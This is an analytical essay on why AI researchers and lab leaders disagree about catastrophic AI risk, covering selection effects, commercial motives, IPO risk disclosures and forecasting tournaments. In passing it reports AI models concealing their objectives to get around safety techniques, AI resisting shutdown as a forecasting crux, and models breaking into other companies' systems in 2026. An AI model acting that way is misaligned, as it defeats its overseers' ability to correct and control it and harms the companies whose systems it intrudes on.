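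Hinton worked at Google until May 2023, so he was an insider. In interviews after he left, he gave two main reasons for changing his mind. One was that PaLM, a Google language model, could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a test of real understanding. The other came from trying to design computers that worked more like brains. He concluded that digital computers have a great advantage, because thousands of copies of one model can each learn something different and share it immediately, while people can pass on what they know only slowly, in words. Google had published examples of PaLM explaining jokes in April 2022, and anyone can follow the argument about copies. Using the models himself may have made their abilities more vivid to Hinton, but neither reason he gave depended on secret information.

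Bengio worked at a university in Montreal and has traced his change of mind to ChatGPT, which anybody could use. The reasons he gives in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* are all public arguments, such as that superhuman abilities might be only a few years away, and that an AI without a body could still manipulate people or pay them to act for it. In 2023 he said that he had spent weeks asking others to convince him he shouldn't worry, that nobody had, and that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. That remark appears in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence. The page's editors chose worried experts.

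Hinton and Bengio had decades of experience and changed their minds within months, which counts against the idea that priors explain everything. Their cases count just as much against the idea that inside knowledge was decisive, since access to private evidence doesn't predict which of Hinton, Bengio and LeCun became worried. Hinton had access to a lab's unreleased models and Bengio didn't, but both grew more worried at the same time. LeCun had access to Meta's models, knew both men well and heard the same arguments, and his p(doom) stayed below 1%.

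Dan Hendrycks moved even further. In 2023, while directing the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, he said his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. His odds therefore rose from about 1:4 to more than 4:1, an increase of roughly 16-fold or more.

Evan Hubinger, by contrast, may have become much less worried while working at a frontier lab, but the two figures for him don't show whether he did. The outside tally that had Daniel Kokotajlo at 65% also listed Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, as having been at 80% about a year before. His 2026 figure is much lower, but the 80% may not be accurate or comparable, because it is secondhand and has no defined outcome or time frame. If it covered any permanent disaster at any time, it could be consistent with a much lower chance of extinction within a decade. The 80% figure does suggest that he was already very worried when he joined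 Anthropic or soon afterwards, since it dates from about 2022 and he came from MIRI around the start of 2023.

### How labs collect like-minded people

Hubinger's move from MIRI to Anthropic is an example of selection. In *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)*, the economist Eric Van den Steen (2010) modelled how selection can give a company shared beliefs without anybody planning it. In his model, people openly disagree about the best course of action, and each expects better decisions from colleagues who agree with them. Managers therefore tend to hire people who share their beliefs, and people tend to apply to firms whose decisions they would agree with. Employees also learn together, mostly from the projects their manager chose. At a lab whose leaders fear deceptive AI, staff will see many results from tests for deception and fewer from the projects that less worried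 leaders would have funded.

DeepMind did some of this selection openly. Legg told TIME that when he interviewed applicants, he would bring up how soon human-level AI might arrive and its risks, to "see how they react to it". He said that many people found such ideas "completely bonkers", and he wanted to know how comfortable applicants were with them. Other people selected themselves. Victoria Krakovna, for example, cofounded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks of this kind, before she became a researcher at DeepMind. In 2023 she estimated, "off the top of my head", that she had about a 20% chance of dying from AI before 2100.

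Lila Ibrahim, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, told TIME that conversations with her colleague Legg had led her to worry about her children's future. She also signed the 2023 statement on extinction (Fortune, 2026). Legg's own view was more than ten years old. An outsider who knew only that a senior executive at the company was worried might guess instead that she had seen something alarming in the lab.

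Hiring and departures alone can make a lab's staff much more worried than the field they come from. In a hypothetical example, the field is split evenly between worried people, who put the risk at 10%, and calm people, who put it at 1%. A lab with a reputation for concern attracts three worried recruits for every calm one, so 75 of its first 100 employees are worried. Each year 20% of the calm employees leave because they find the lab's priorities silly, and 5% of the worried ones leave too. The lab fills the vacancies in the same three-to-one ratio. After ten years about 89 of its 100 employees are worried, though nobody has changed their mind or seen anything new. If several labs recruited like this, insiders as a group would look as if they knew something alarming.

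In Van den Steen's model, shared beliefs are also stronger among more important employees, presumably because a firm loses more if it disagrees with the people who make its biggest decisions. This could be another reason why more senior people at Anthropic are more concerned, as Samuel Marks says they are. In the model, senior staff can all be worried without having seen anything that junior staff haven't.

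Real labs seem less uniform than the model might suggest, since colleagues at the same lab disagree widely. One reason may be that p(doom) makes little difference to most jobs. An engineer who says 1% and another who says 30% can work on the same training run if they agree on how to make it faster. Sorting should be stronger in safety teams and among executives, who decide how long to delay a release or how much computing power to use for safety tests. Legg's screening also seems to have been far from complete. In 2023, the internal group he had started for people interested in human-level AI had around 600 members, about a quarter of DeepMind's staff.

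### Two departures from OpenAI

The founding of Anthropic is a good test because the two sides had just been working at the same company. Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. When they left, they knew roughly what the senior colleagues who stayed knew about the technology, but they disagreed with them about how to develop it safely and whom to trust with it. Any difference in outlook between the two companies in the first weeks after the split must have come almost entirely from who left and who stayed.

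This fits Van den Steen's account well, except that the company's early staff included both pessimists and optimists, as Olah wrote, even though the founders had chosen one another partly for their concern about safety. People had sorted themselves by what they wanted a lab to do, and they could agree on that while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe was.

The departures of 2024 are less clear-cut. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led the superalignment team with him, left in May. Leike went to Anthropic, and John Schulman, another OpenAI cofounder, followed in August. Three of them had stated their views on risk in 2023. Kokotajlo put the probability of doom at 70%, close to the 65% in the earlier tally. Leike said his figure was probably between 10% and 90%. Sutskever warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction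 and that nobody had a way to control it. These departures presumably lowered the average estimate at OpenAI and may have raised Anthropic's a little, without anyone revising their own estimate.

However, both had learned something inside the company that changed their minds about staying, though it was more about its managers than its models. Kokotajlo said that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This lab-specific evidence matters for the risk because whether a lab takes precautions affects whether its AI causes a catastrophe. So selection and private evidence both played a part. People who already feared AI saw how their employer was behaving and left, while colleagues who feared it less could see the same behaviour and stay.

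### Why people who build AI tend to be optimists

A different kind of selection affects everyone at the labs. People who found or join a frontier lab have usually decided that building advanced AI is better than leaving it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows why people who go ahead in situations like this are often too optimistic.

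They imagine several people who can each start a project that will affect everybody. All of them want to do what is best for the world, but each has only a rough estimate of the project's value. If the project is harmful, most of them will see that and hold back, but it takes only one overestimate for the project to go ahead. If each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking that the project is good, and N people decide independently, then:

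chance that at least one goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose that the project's true value is −1, and that people's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would go ahead 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58%. The highest of the five estimates is about +0.16 on average, so the most optimistic person typically sees a small benefit in a harmful project. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased in advance. The average of the five estimates would be fairly accurate, but the project goes ahead if the highest one is positive.

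In this model, optimists are people who think the project is worthwhile, and they can also think it is dangerous. The model can therefore apply to Anthropic's founders, who were among the more worried people at OpenAI. If they had put the chance of disaster at 25% with their lab and 30% without it, they would have had a good reason to build it. Someone just as worried who expected a new lab to speed up the race and raise the risk to 35% would have stayed away, so of the two, only the founders would now be inside a frontier lab.

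The model also fits AI labs imperfectly because Bostrom and colleagues assume that a project has the same value whoever carries it out, whereas founders of AI labs tend to believe that powerful AI is coming anyway and would be safer in their hands. The founders also did not make their decisions independently. OpenAI's founders were partly reacting to Google's lead, and Anthropic's were reacting to OpenAI.

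People can also correct for the curse. Someone deciding whether to go ahead can reason that their decision matters only if everyone else has held back, in which case their own estimate is probably too high. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when two people could start a project, each should act only if its value seems to be above 0.54. When four people could start it, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* stresses that the curse depends on people failing to reason this way. A founder who reasoned this way would ask why so many well-informed people had declined to build such systems, and would treat their reluctance as evidence.

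This selection removes people at both ends of the range. Most people who think that building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone refuse to help build it, and many who think it is a fantasy never apply. Those who join tend to believe that the technology will be powerful and that the danger is manageable. So it is hard to say whether selection makes insiders look more or less worried than similar outsiders. They probably look more worried than the average computer scientist, but in Bensinger's survey OpenAI's staff looked less worried than MIRI's. In both cases, much of the difference would have existed before they took their jobs.

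### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Some researchers think sceptics are calm because they don't know the case for concern. Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that an AI with almost any goal will also seek things that help it reach that goal, such as staying switched on. 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest.

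Field also found that certain opinions tended to go together. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think the risks were overstated and to want human-level AI sooner. Those who saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation. They were more likely to be safety researchers and were slightly less familiar with standard machine learning.

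Field suggests that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than real disagreement does. The evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers. A small group could have produced much of this correlation. At most ten or so respondents were safety researchers, many of them recruited through a single fellowship in Cambridge. They know terms like this from their work, and they disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

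Concern about AI could also lead to knowledge of it. Someone who already fears AI will read about it, learn the vocabulary and perhaps make a career of it. Theologians are more likely than most people to believe in God, but few people would conclude that studying theology convinced them.

One part of the survey tested whether the arguments change minds. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short texts to read. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, a coauthor of a leading AI textbook, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Afterwards people were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Most adults wouldn't abandon a view of their own field after five minutes of reading, so we can infer little from this about the effect of months of study. Bengio changed his mind after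 much longer reflection.

The sample also limits what the survey can show about the labs. Only about one in ten people invited took part, and those interested in AI safety may have been more willing to reply. At most 18 respondents worked in industry, and Field didn't report whether any were at a frontier lab. Insiders are probably more familiar with these ideas than the average academic. But about one in seven respondents who knew about scalable oversight still thought that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. LeCun has argued about these ideas in public for years, so unfamiliarity can't explain why he is calm.

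## Do commercial and political interests shape what is said?

Yann LeCun dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe while working at Meta, which earns nearly all its money from advertising and wants AI in as many of its products as possible. Dario Amodei warns of catastrophe while running Anthropic, which presents itself to business customers as the careful lab. Critics of both men have pointed out that each man's view suits his company.

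Interests could produce this match in two ways. They could change what insiders believe, so that someone who says 25% means it but would have settled on another figure in another job. Or they could change only what insiders say in public. Biased beliefs would help explain why people who see similar evidence disagree. If insiders are only adjusting their statements, their private estimates could be closer together or further apart than the published ones.

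An experiment suggests that interests can change beliefs. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the same papers from a real lawsuit over a road accident and assigned each person to the plaintiff's side or the defendant's. People on the plaintiff's side guessed that a judge would award more, even though everyone was offered a bonus for guessing correctly. The gap was smaller among people who learned their side only after reading the papers. Lab staff mostly see their lab's evidence after they have joined, like the participants who knew their side from the start. But lab staff chose their side, so some of the difference between labs would exist even without this effect.

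### The charge that fear sells

In October 2025 David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into writing rules that would favour it over smaller companies. LeCun has said much the same about labs that warn of extinction.

The charge is most persuasive when a warning comes with a proposal that would hurt competitors. On July 27, 2026, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*. He also wanted tighter controls on the chips and the distillation (training one model on another's outputs) that help China build powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese open-weight models have matched the abilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models and are much cheaper to run, according to SiliconANGLE's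 *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). Anthropic has never released an open-weight model, so the controls would handicap its cheapest rivals without affecting its own products.

A warning about a product can also advertise it. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model presented "very real risks" to cybersecurity and could wreak havoc in the financial system if it fell into the wrong hands. A bank's security chief who read that would have had reason both to fear the model and to want it. Ortutay (2026) wrote in the Associated Press article *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

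Warnings can attract staff too. The State of AI reports that Jacob Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* he had joined Anthropic for its safety reputation. This is direct evidence that the reputation helps with hiring, though Coxon didn't stay long.

Elon Musk faces a similar charge. In March 2023, the month he incorporated xAI, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. A pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up. But Musk had been calling AI a grave threat since at least 2014, so his stake in xAI can't explain why he believed it, though it may have influenced the remedy he chose.

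Most leaders of the companies that have earned the most from AI have played down its dangers, which suggests that talk of extinction is not good for business in general. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to rival AI developers, told the *New Yorker* that year that he had never worried about the technology. Defenders of the claim could reply that Nvidia and Microsoft already had customers and reputations, while a young lab needed a way to stand out. That is plausible, but it limits the claim to a few companies at an early stage.

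### The charge that labs play the danger down

Coxon says executives tone down their fears for the press. They would have at least as much reason to do this as to exaggerate, because a frightened public may demand laws, customers may hesitate and investors may sell.

The best documented example is from 2014. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting that year to persuade him to stop talking about the dangers of AI, and brought some Facebook researchers, including LeCun. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would do the world harm. He may well have thought the fears were silly, since he called them "more hysterical" than valid in an interview two years later. But in Metz's account he was worried about how the fears would affect politicians, whether or not the fears were justified.

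Sam Altman's tone changed as OpenAI grew. In 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. In November 2023 he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His September 2024 essay on the "Intelligence Age" didn't mention extinction, and the only specific harm it discussed was disruption to jobs. He could have honestly become calmer, because chatbots mostly did what people asked. But OpenAI was also raising a lot of money, and in 2024 it joined Google and Meta in opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm. Musk backed the bill, and Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. So the two labs whose leaders give the highest risk estimates were the most willing to accept a law that would also have bound them.

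By 2026 people who were less worried about catastrophic risk were arguing less that the danger is small and more that the measures against it would be worse. According to Axios, Zuckerberg argued on July 28 that giving everyone access to "personal superintelligence" would help stop a few firms and states from running the future. This argument is serious if the main danger is that somebody will monopolise a superintelligence, but much weaker if the danger is an AI that nobody controls, because wide access means more people have copies, and no company can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

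The argument also suits Meta's business. Fortune (2025) described Meta's AI work more as an extension of its "product machine" than as an attempt to solve humanity's greatest problems. A company that earns its money from people using its apps loses little by giving a model away, while a lab that sells access to models could lose a lot.

On August 23 Altman made a related argument on the entrepreneur David Senra's podcast. He criticised people who are "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they would trade a lot of liberty for safety. SiliconANGLE wrote that this was almost certainly aimed at Amodei, who has become closely associated with a 25% estimate. But Altman did not say that Amodei's figure was too high. In the same interview he said that he too worried about AI escaping human control, and that fear of this could give a few people control of everything. Someone could accept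 the 25% and still agree with him. Altman also had a commercial reason to make his main rival look like a threat to freedom. OpenAI sells closed models, though in July it signed a letter in favour of open-weight AI. Altman also told reporters that its researchers had helped to shape that month's staff letter on slowing development.

### Stated risk and business position

If business interests determine what labs say about risk, labs in similar business positions should say similar things. The table lists each lab's business position and the best-known public statement from its leaders.

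| Lab | Openness of models | Main source of money | Shares | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Closed; no open-weight models | Business customers, investors | Listed November 2026 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| OpenAI | Best models closed; two smaller ones open | Subscriptions, business customers, investors | Private; no listing planned for 2026 | No figure; 10% would be unacceptable |
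| Google DeepMind | Best models closed; smaller ones open | Alphabet, mostly from advertising | Alphabet has been listed since 2004 | "Not zero" |
| Meta | Llama models open | Advertising | Listed since 2012 | No figure; "novel safety concerns" |
| xAI | Mostly closed; some older models open | SpaceX and its investors | SpaceX listed June 2026 | 10% or 20% |

The commercial explanation fits the advertising companies best. Alphabet earned more than 70% of its 2025 revenue from online advertising, and Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201 billion for the year. Neither company's leaders have given a figure for the risk of catastrophe. Both companies have large, profitable businesses that new laws or a public panic about AI could damage, and to stay in business, neither needs to convince investors that AI is powerful.

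The other columns are less helpful. Labs with very different messages mostly keep their models closed. Plans to list shares don't predict more guarded statements either, since Amodei's warnings became more urgent in the two months before Anthropic's listing. SpaceX also promoted AI to investors, telling them that it made up 93% of a $28.5 trillion market open to the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Musk's estimate of the danger was two years old by then.

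With only five labs, somebody could find a business characteristic to match almost any pattern of statements. Beliefs could also shape business choices. Anthropic's founders were worried before they had a company, and people who think a model could be dangerous have a reason not to publish it. Google DeepMind fits the advertising explanation least well. It belongs to an advertising company, yet its cofounders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

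### What would count against a motive?

A critic can find a motive to explain any statement. The critic can say that Amodei's warnings are advertising and that Altman's reassurances are meant to calm investors. If Altman had given the warnings and Amodei the reassurances, a critic could have explained that just as easily. We therefore learn little from pointing to a motive unless it predicts something that sincere belief does not.

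Suppose that 60% of sincerely worried lab leaders would warn the public, and that 50% of cynical ones would do so because warnings are good advertising. A sincere leader is then only 1.2 times as likely as a cynical one to give a warning (a likelihood ratio of 1.2), so a warning barely helps to tell them apart. But if 20% of sincerely worried employees would give up valuable shares to issue a warning, and only 1% of insincere ones would, the likelihood ratio is 20. An observer who began with even odds on the speaker's sincerity should end at 20 to 1, or about 95%.

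The two claims about interests also need different tests. If interests change only what people say, their private messages and the documents they are legally liable for should differ from their interviews. If interests change what people believe, their private messages will match their public statements, but their views should shift when they gain or lose a stake in a lab.

### People who paid to speak

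Coxon left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation, as The Next Web noted. That makes it hard to see his warning as Anthropic's marketing. He may have gained in other ways, such as fame, but he could have had that and the shares by waiting two months. Giving up the shares is good evidence that he believes what he said. It is weaker evidence about the executives whose fears he described, because he could be sincere and still have misjudged them.

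Daniel Kokotajlo risked more when he left OpenAI in 2024. In May of that year, Vox reported that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Before then, outsiders could infer almost nothing from former staff's silence about how worried they were.

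Staff who spoke up without resigning also took a risk. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks supported Coxon about a month before Anthropic expected to start marketing its shares. Sacks responded that the company must pause the offering until someone had investigated the claims. The listing went ahead, but Hubinger and Marks couldn't have known that it would. They presumably owned shares, so they would have had little reason to put the sale in doubt for publicity, which Anthropic already had plenty of.

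Anthropic has accepted losses over some of its principles. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow the military unrestricted lawful use of its models, including for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and by September had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere. In June the government imposed an export control on Anthropic's newest models, and the company sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against it, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value the shares less.

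These costs are evidence against the idea that Anthropic's stand on safety is only a sales tactic. But the dispute with the Pentagon was about surveillance and weapons, and a company could take Anthropic's position on those while thinking the chance of extinction was one in a thousand.

### After people leave

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Mrinank Sharma warned that "the world is in peril" when he resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and Alex Turner backed Coxon about three months after leaving Google DeepMind. These examples suggest that a job at a lab can keep worried people quiet, which fits the charge that people at labs play down the risks. They don't show how common this is, because people who leave a lab unworried are unlikely to announce it.

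Paul Christiano's stake changed in the other direction. In 2023, two years after leaving OpenAI, he said the chance of doom might rise to about 50-50 shortly after AI reached human level (Fortune, 2023). In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That week he still warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control, although that phrase is vaguer than the figures he used to give.

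LeCun no longer works for Meta and still thinks doom very unlikely, so Meta's interests can't explain why he holds that view today. But his new company is pursuing an alternative to the language models that the other labs sell, which gives him a different commercial reason to call those models overrated.

### Private messages in court

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, first filed in 2024, made many of the founders' early emails public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. Three months earlier he had published a blog post on the threat from superhuman AI. The email shows that he took the subject just as seriously in private, when he had no customers to impress and no company yet to promote. In 2016 Musk told colleagues that the thought of DeepMind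 winning the race was causing him extreme mental stress.

Other emails support the suspicion that interests affect what labs say. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman that the company should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. OpenAI published the exchange in 2024 in response to the lawsuit. The founders seem to have sincerely believed in the danger while being tactical in how they described their plans.

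The emails are a decade old, and lawyers chose most of them to help one side or the other. They show that Altman's early alarm was probably genuine, but they don't show whether his later calm is genuine too. Little comparable material about risk has become public from the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or Meta.

### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the main risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. The State of AI argues that this makes Anthropic's prospectus, made public on October 26, 2026, a different kind of statement from its earlier warnings, which had little downside for the company and helped its brand.

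*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people "within our organization" share this concern. The company said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure how well aligned they are as a result. It also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

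The other companies' filings describe much milder risks. Alphabet's annual report for 2025 has two paragraphs on the risks of developing and using AI. They list harmful content, inaccuracy, discrimination, privacy and cybersecurity, and say that some uses "may have broad effects on society", including effects on employment and human rights. They do not mention extinction or loss of control, though Hassabis and Sundar Pichai have both publicly acknowledged such risks. Meta's annual reports have described similar problems, including harmful content, bias and cybersecurity.

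Reporters who read SpaceX's filing described AI risks that were closer to scandal than to catastrophe. The company warned that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexualised images made by its chatbot, Grok, as Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters. It also listed Grok's looser modes as a risk, according to PC Gamer. Musk has put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% or 20%, which would seem to matter more to a shareholder than either of these risks.

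Legal liability deters false reassurance much more than it deters exaggeration. A company that leaves out a serious risk may face a lawsuit, while one that lists a far-fetched risk usually loses nothing. As Satter and colleagues point out, risk factors also protect a company against later claims, and a company needn't expect everything it lists to happen. Anthropic's lawyers could have insisted on the sentence about humanity even if its executives thought the chance was tiny. We therefore can't conclude from these disclosures that Anthropic means its warnings and that the other companies hide theirs.

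Leaving out extinction doesn't prove that a company is hiding anything, either. Risk factors cover threats to the value of the shares, and investors could not sue over an event that killed them all. Filings also omit more ordinary things. SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained that SpaceX's filing didn't mention the departure of xAI's cofounders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Timing also affects what the filings could cover, because Alphabet's report and SpaceX's filing came before the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, and Anthropic's prospectus came after them.

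The length of a risk section doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic's takes up 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing, or 28%, while SpaceX's takes up 38 of more than 250, or at most 15%. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's section and 15,600 in Meta's, from its own listing. But Meta was then Facebook, a social network, and the section by Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400 words. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that despite its length, the filing has little on the risks to people other than investors.

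Even the passages about catastrophe have drawn opposite readings. Mills called them the wildest risk factors in the history of such listings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and has long worried about extinction, concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He noted that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Both readings are reasonable, because the wording is extreme for a prospectus but mild for a company whose chief executive has put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25%. Investors could accept all of it and still think the risk was 1%.

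Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) offers a clearer example of a company changing its tone for investors. SpaceX's filing warned that data centres in orbit and settlements on Mars relied on unproven technology and might never make money, which was far more cautious than Musk's public sales pitch. If Anthropic's public warnings were also a sales pitch, its own filing might have retreated from them further than it did. However, the legal penalty for overstating a risk is so weak that this is only modest evidence of sincerity.

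The filing is more informative about how competition affects Anthropic. The company told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In Mowshowitz's reading, it also said that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to speed up its own AI research, and that it would not slow down alone. This is an uncomfortable admission for a company that markets itself on safety, and it matches Coxon's account of why worried researchers keep working.

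## Do views converge when the same evidence reaches everyone?

Priors, selection and interests can each keep people disagreeing, but they might matter less if everyone had the same evidence and enough time to discuss it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tested this in 2023 using public evidence. Something similar happened by accident in the summer of 2026, when several labs disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, and insiders and outsiders read the same reports within days of one another.

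### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and asked them to work out why. The eleven who were worried were all specialists, recommended by people in the effective altruism movement or by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. The eleven sceptics were two specialists and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. In this kind of study, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to identify what they disagree about and what would change their minds.

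The participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading background material, making forecasts, and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million or its economic output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

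Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, according to results the institute published in 2024. The worried group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and still 208 times as high at the end. Little of even this small movement came from the arguments. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had started giving AI risk after GPT-4 came out.

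Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find that AI systems had certain autonomous abilities, such as resisting attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The institute took a typical pair of opponents, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, and calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap to about 21.5 points, a reduction of only about 5%.

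That average includes the cases in which the answer is unsurprising and hardly anyone changes their estimate. To show how informative the better questions were, the institute described a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives some event a 20% chance. If the event happened, the sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4%, and if it didn't, the estimate would fall to 0.4%. More than tripling an estimate is a substantial change, but 3.4% is still far below 25%.

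Much of the remaining disagreement was about how the world works in general. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Yet the groups nearly agreed about a wider range of harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time, and the worried group gave 40%, so their odds differed by a factor of only about 1.6. The sceptics therefore saw a serious risk from AI, but mostly doubted that it would destroy humanity this century.

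The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, and none of them had access to the labs' secrets. Their discussions show that a very large gap can remain after people share arguments and public evidence, but they don't show whether private evidence would have changed it. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that disagreement also persisted in an earlier, larger tournament. Specialists and superforecasters had incentives to share their best arguments during four months of discussion in 2022, but neither side materially changed the other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025.

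### Forecasts on the eve of the incidents

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' overall medians, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their medians under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

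| Chance of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models (September 10) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

For 2050 and 2100, rapid progress makes the experts' estimate five times as high as slow progress does. Few other pieces of news could matter that much. But the two groups in 2023 were 208-fold apart in odds, so even complete agreement about the speed of progress might have left most of their disagreement in place. (The comparison is rough, because a catastrophe that kills 10% of people is much less severe than the one they were forecasting.)

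Superforecasters made up most of the sceptical side in 2023, but on this panel they were slightly more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. Their median forecast was a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Forecasters disagreed about how likely such harm was to grow into a global catastrophe, and some expected warning events to prompt protective rules before it could.

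The panel gave its answers about six weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so its figures are a useful baseline. The AI models' higher forecasts came afterwards, but they can't show how the incidents changed anyone's mind, because the models weren't on the panel. The models also disagreed with each other, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

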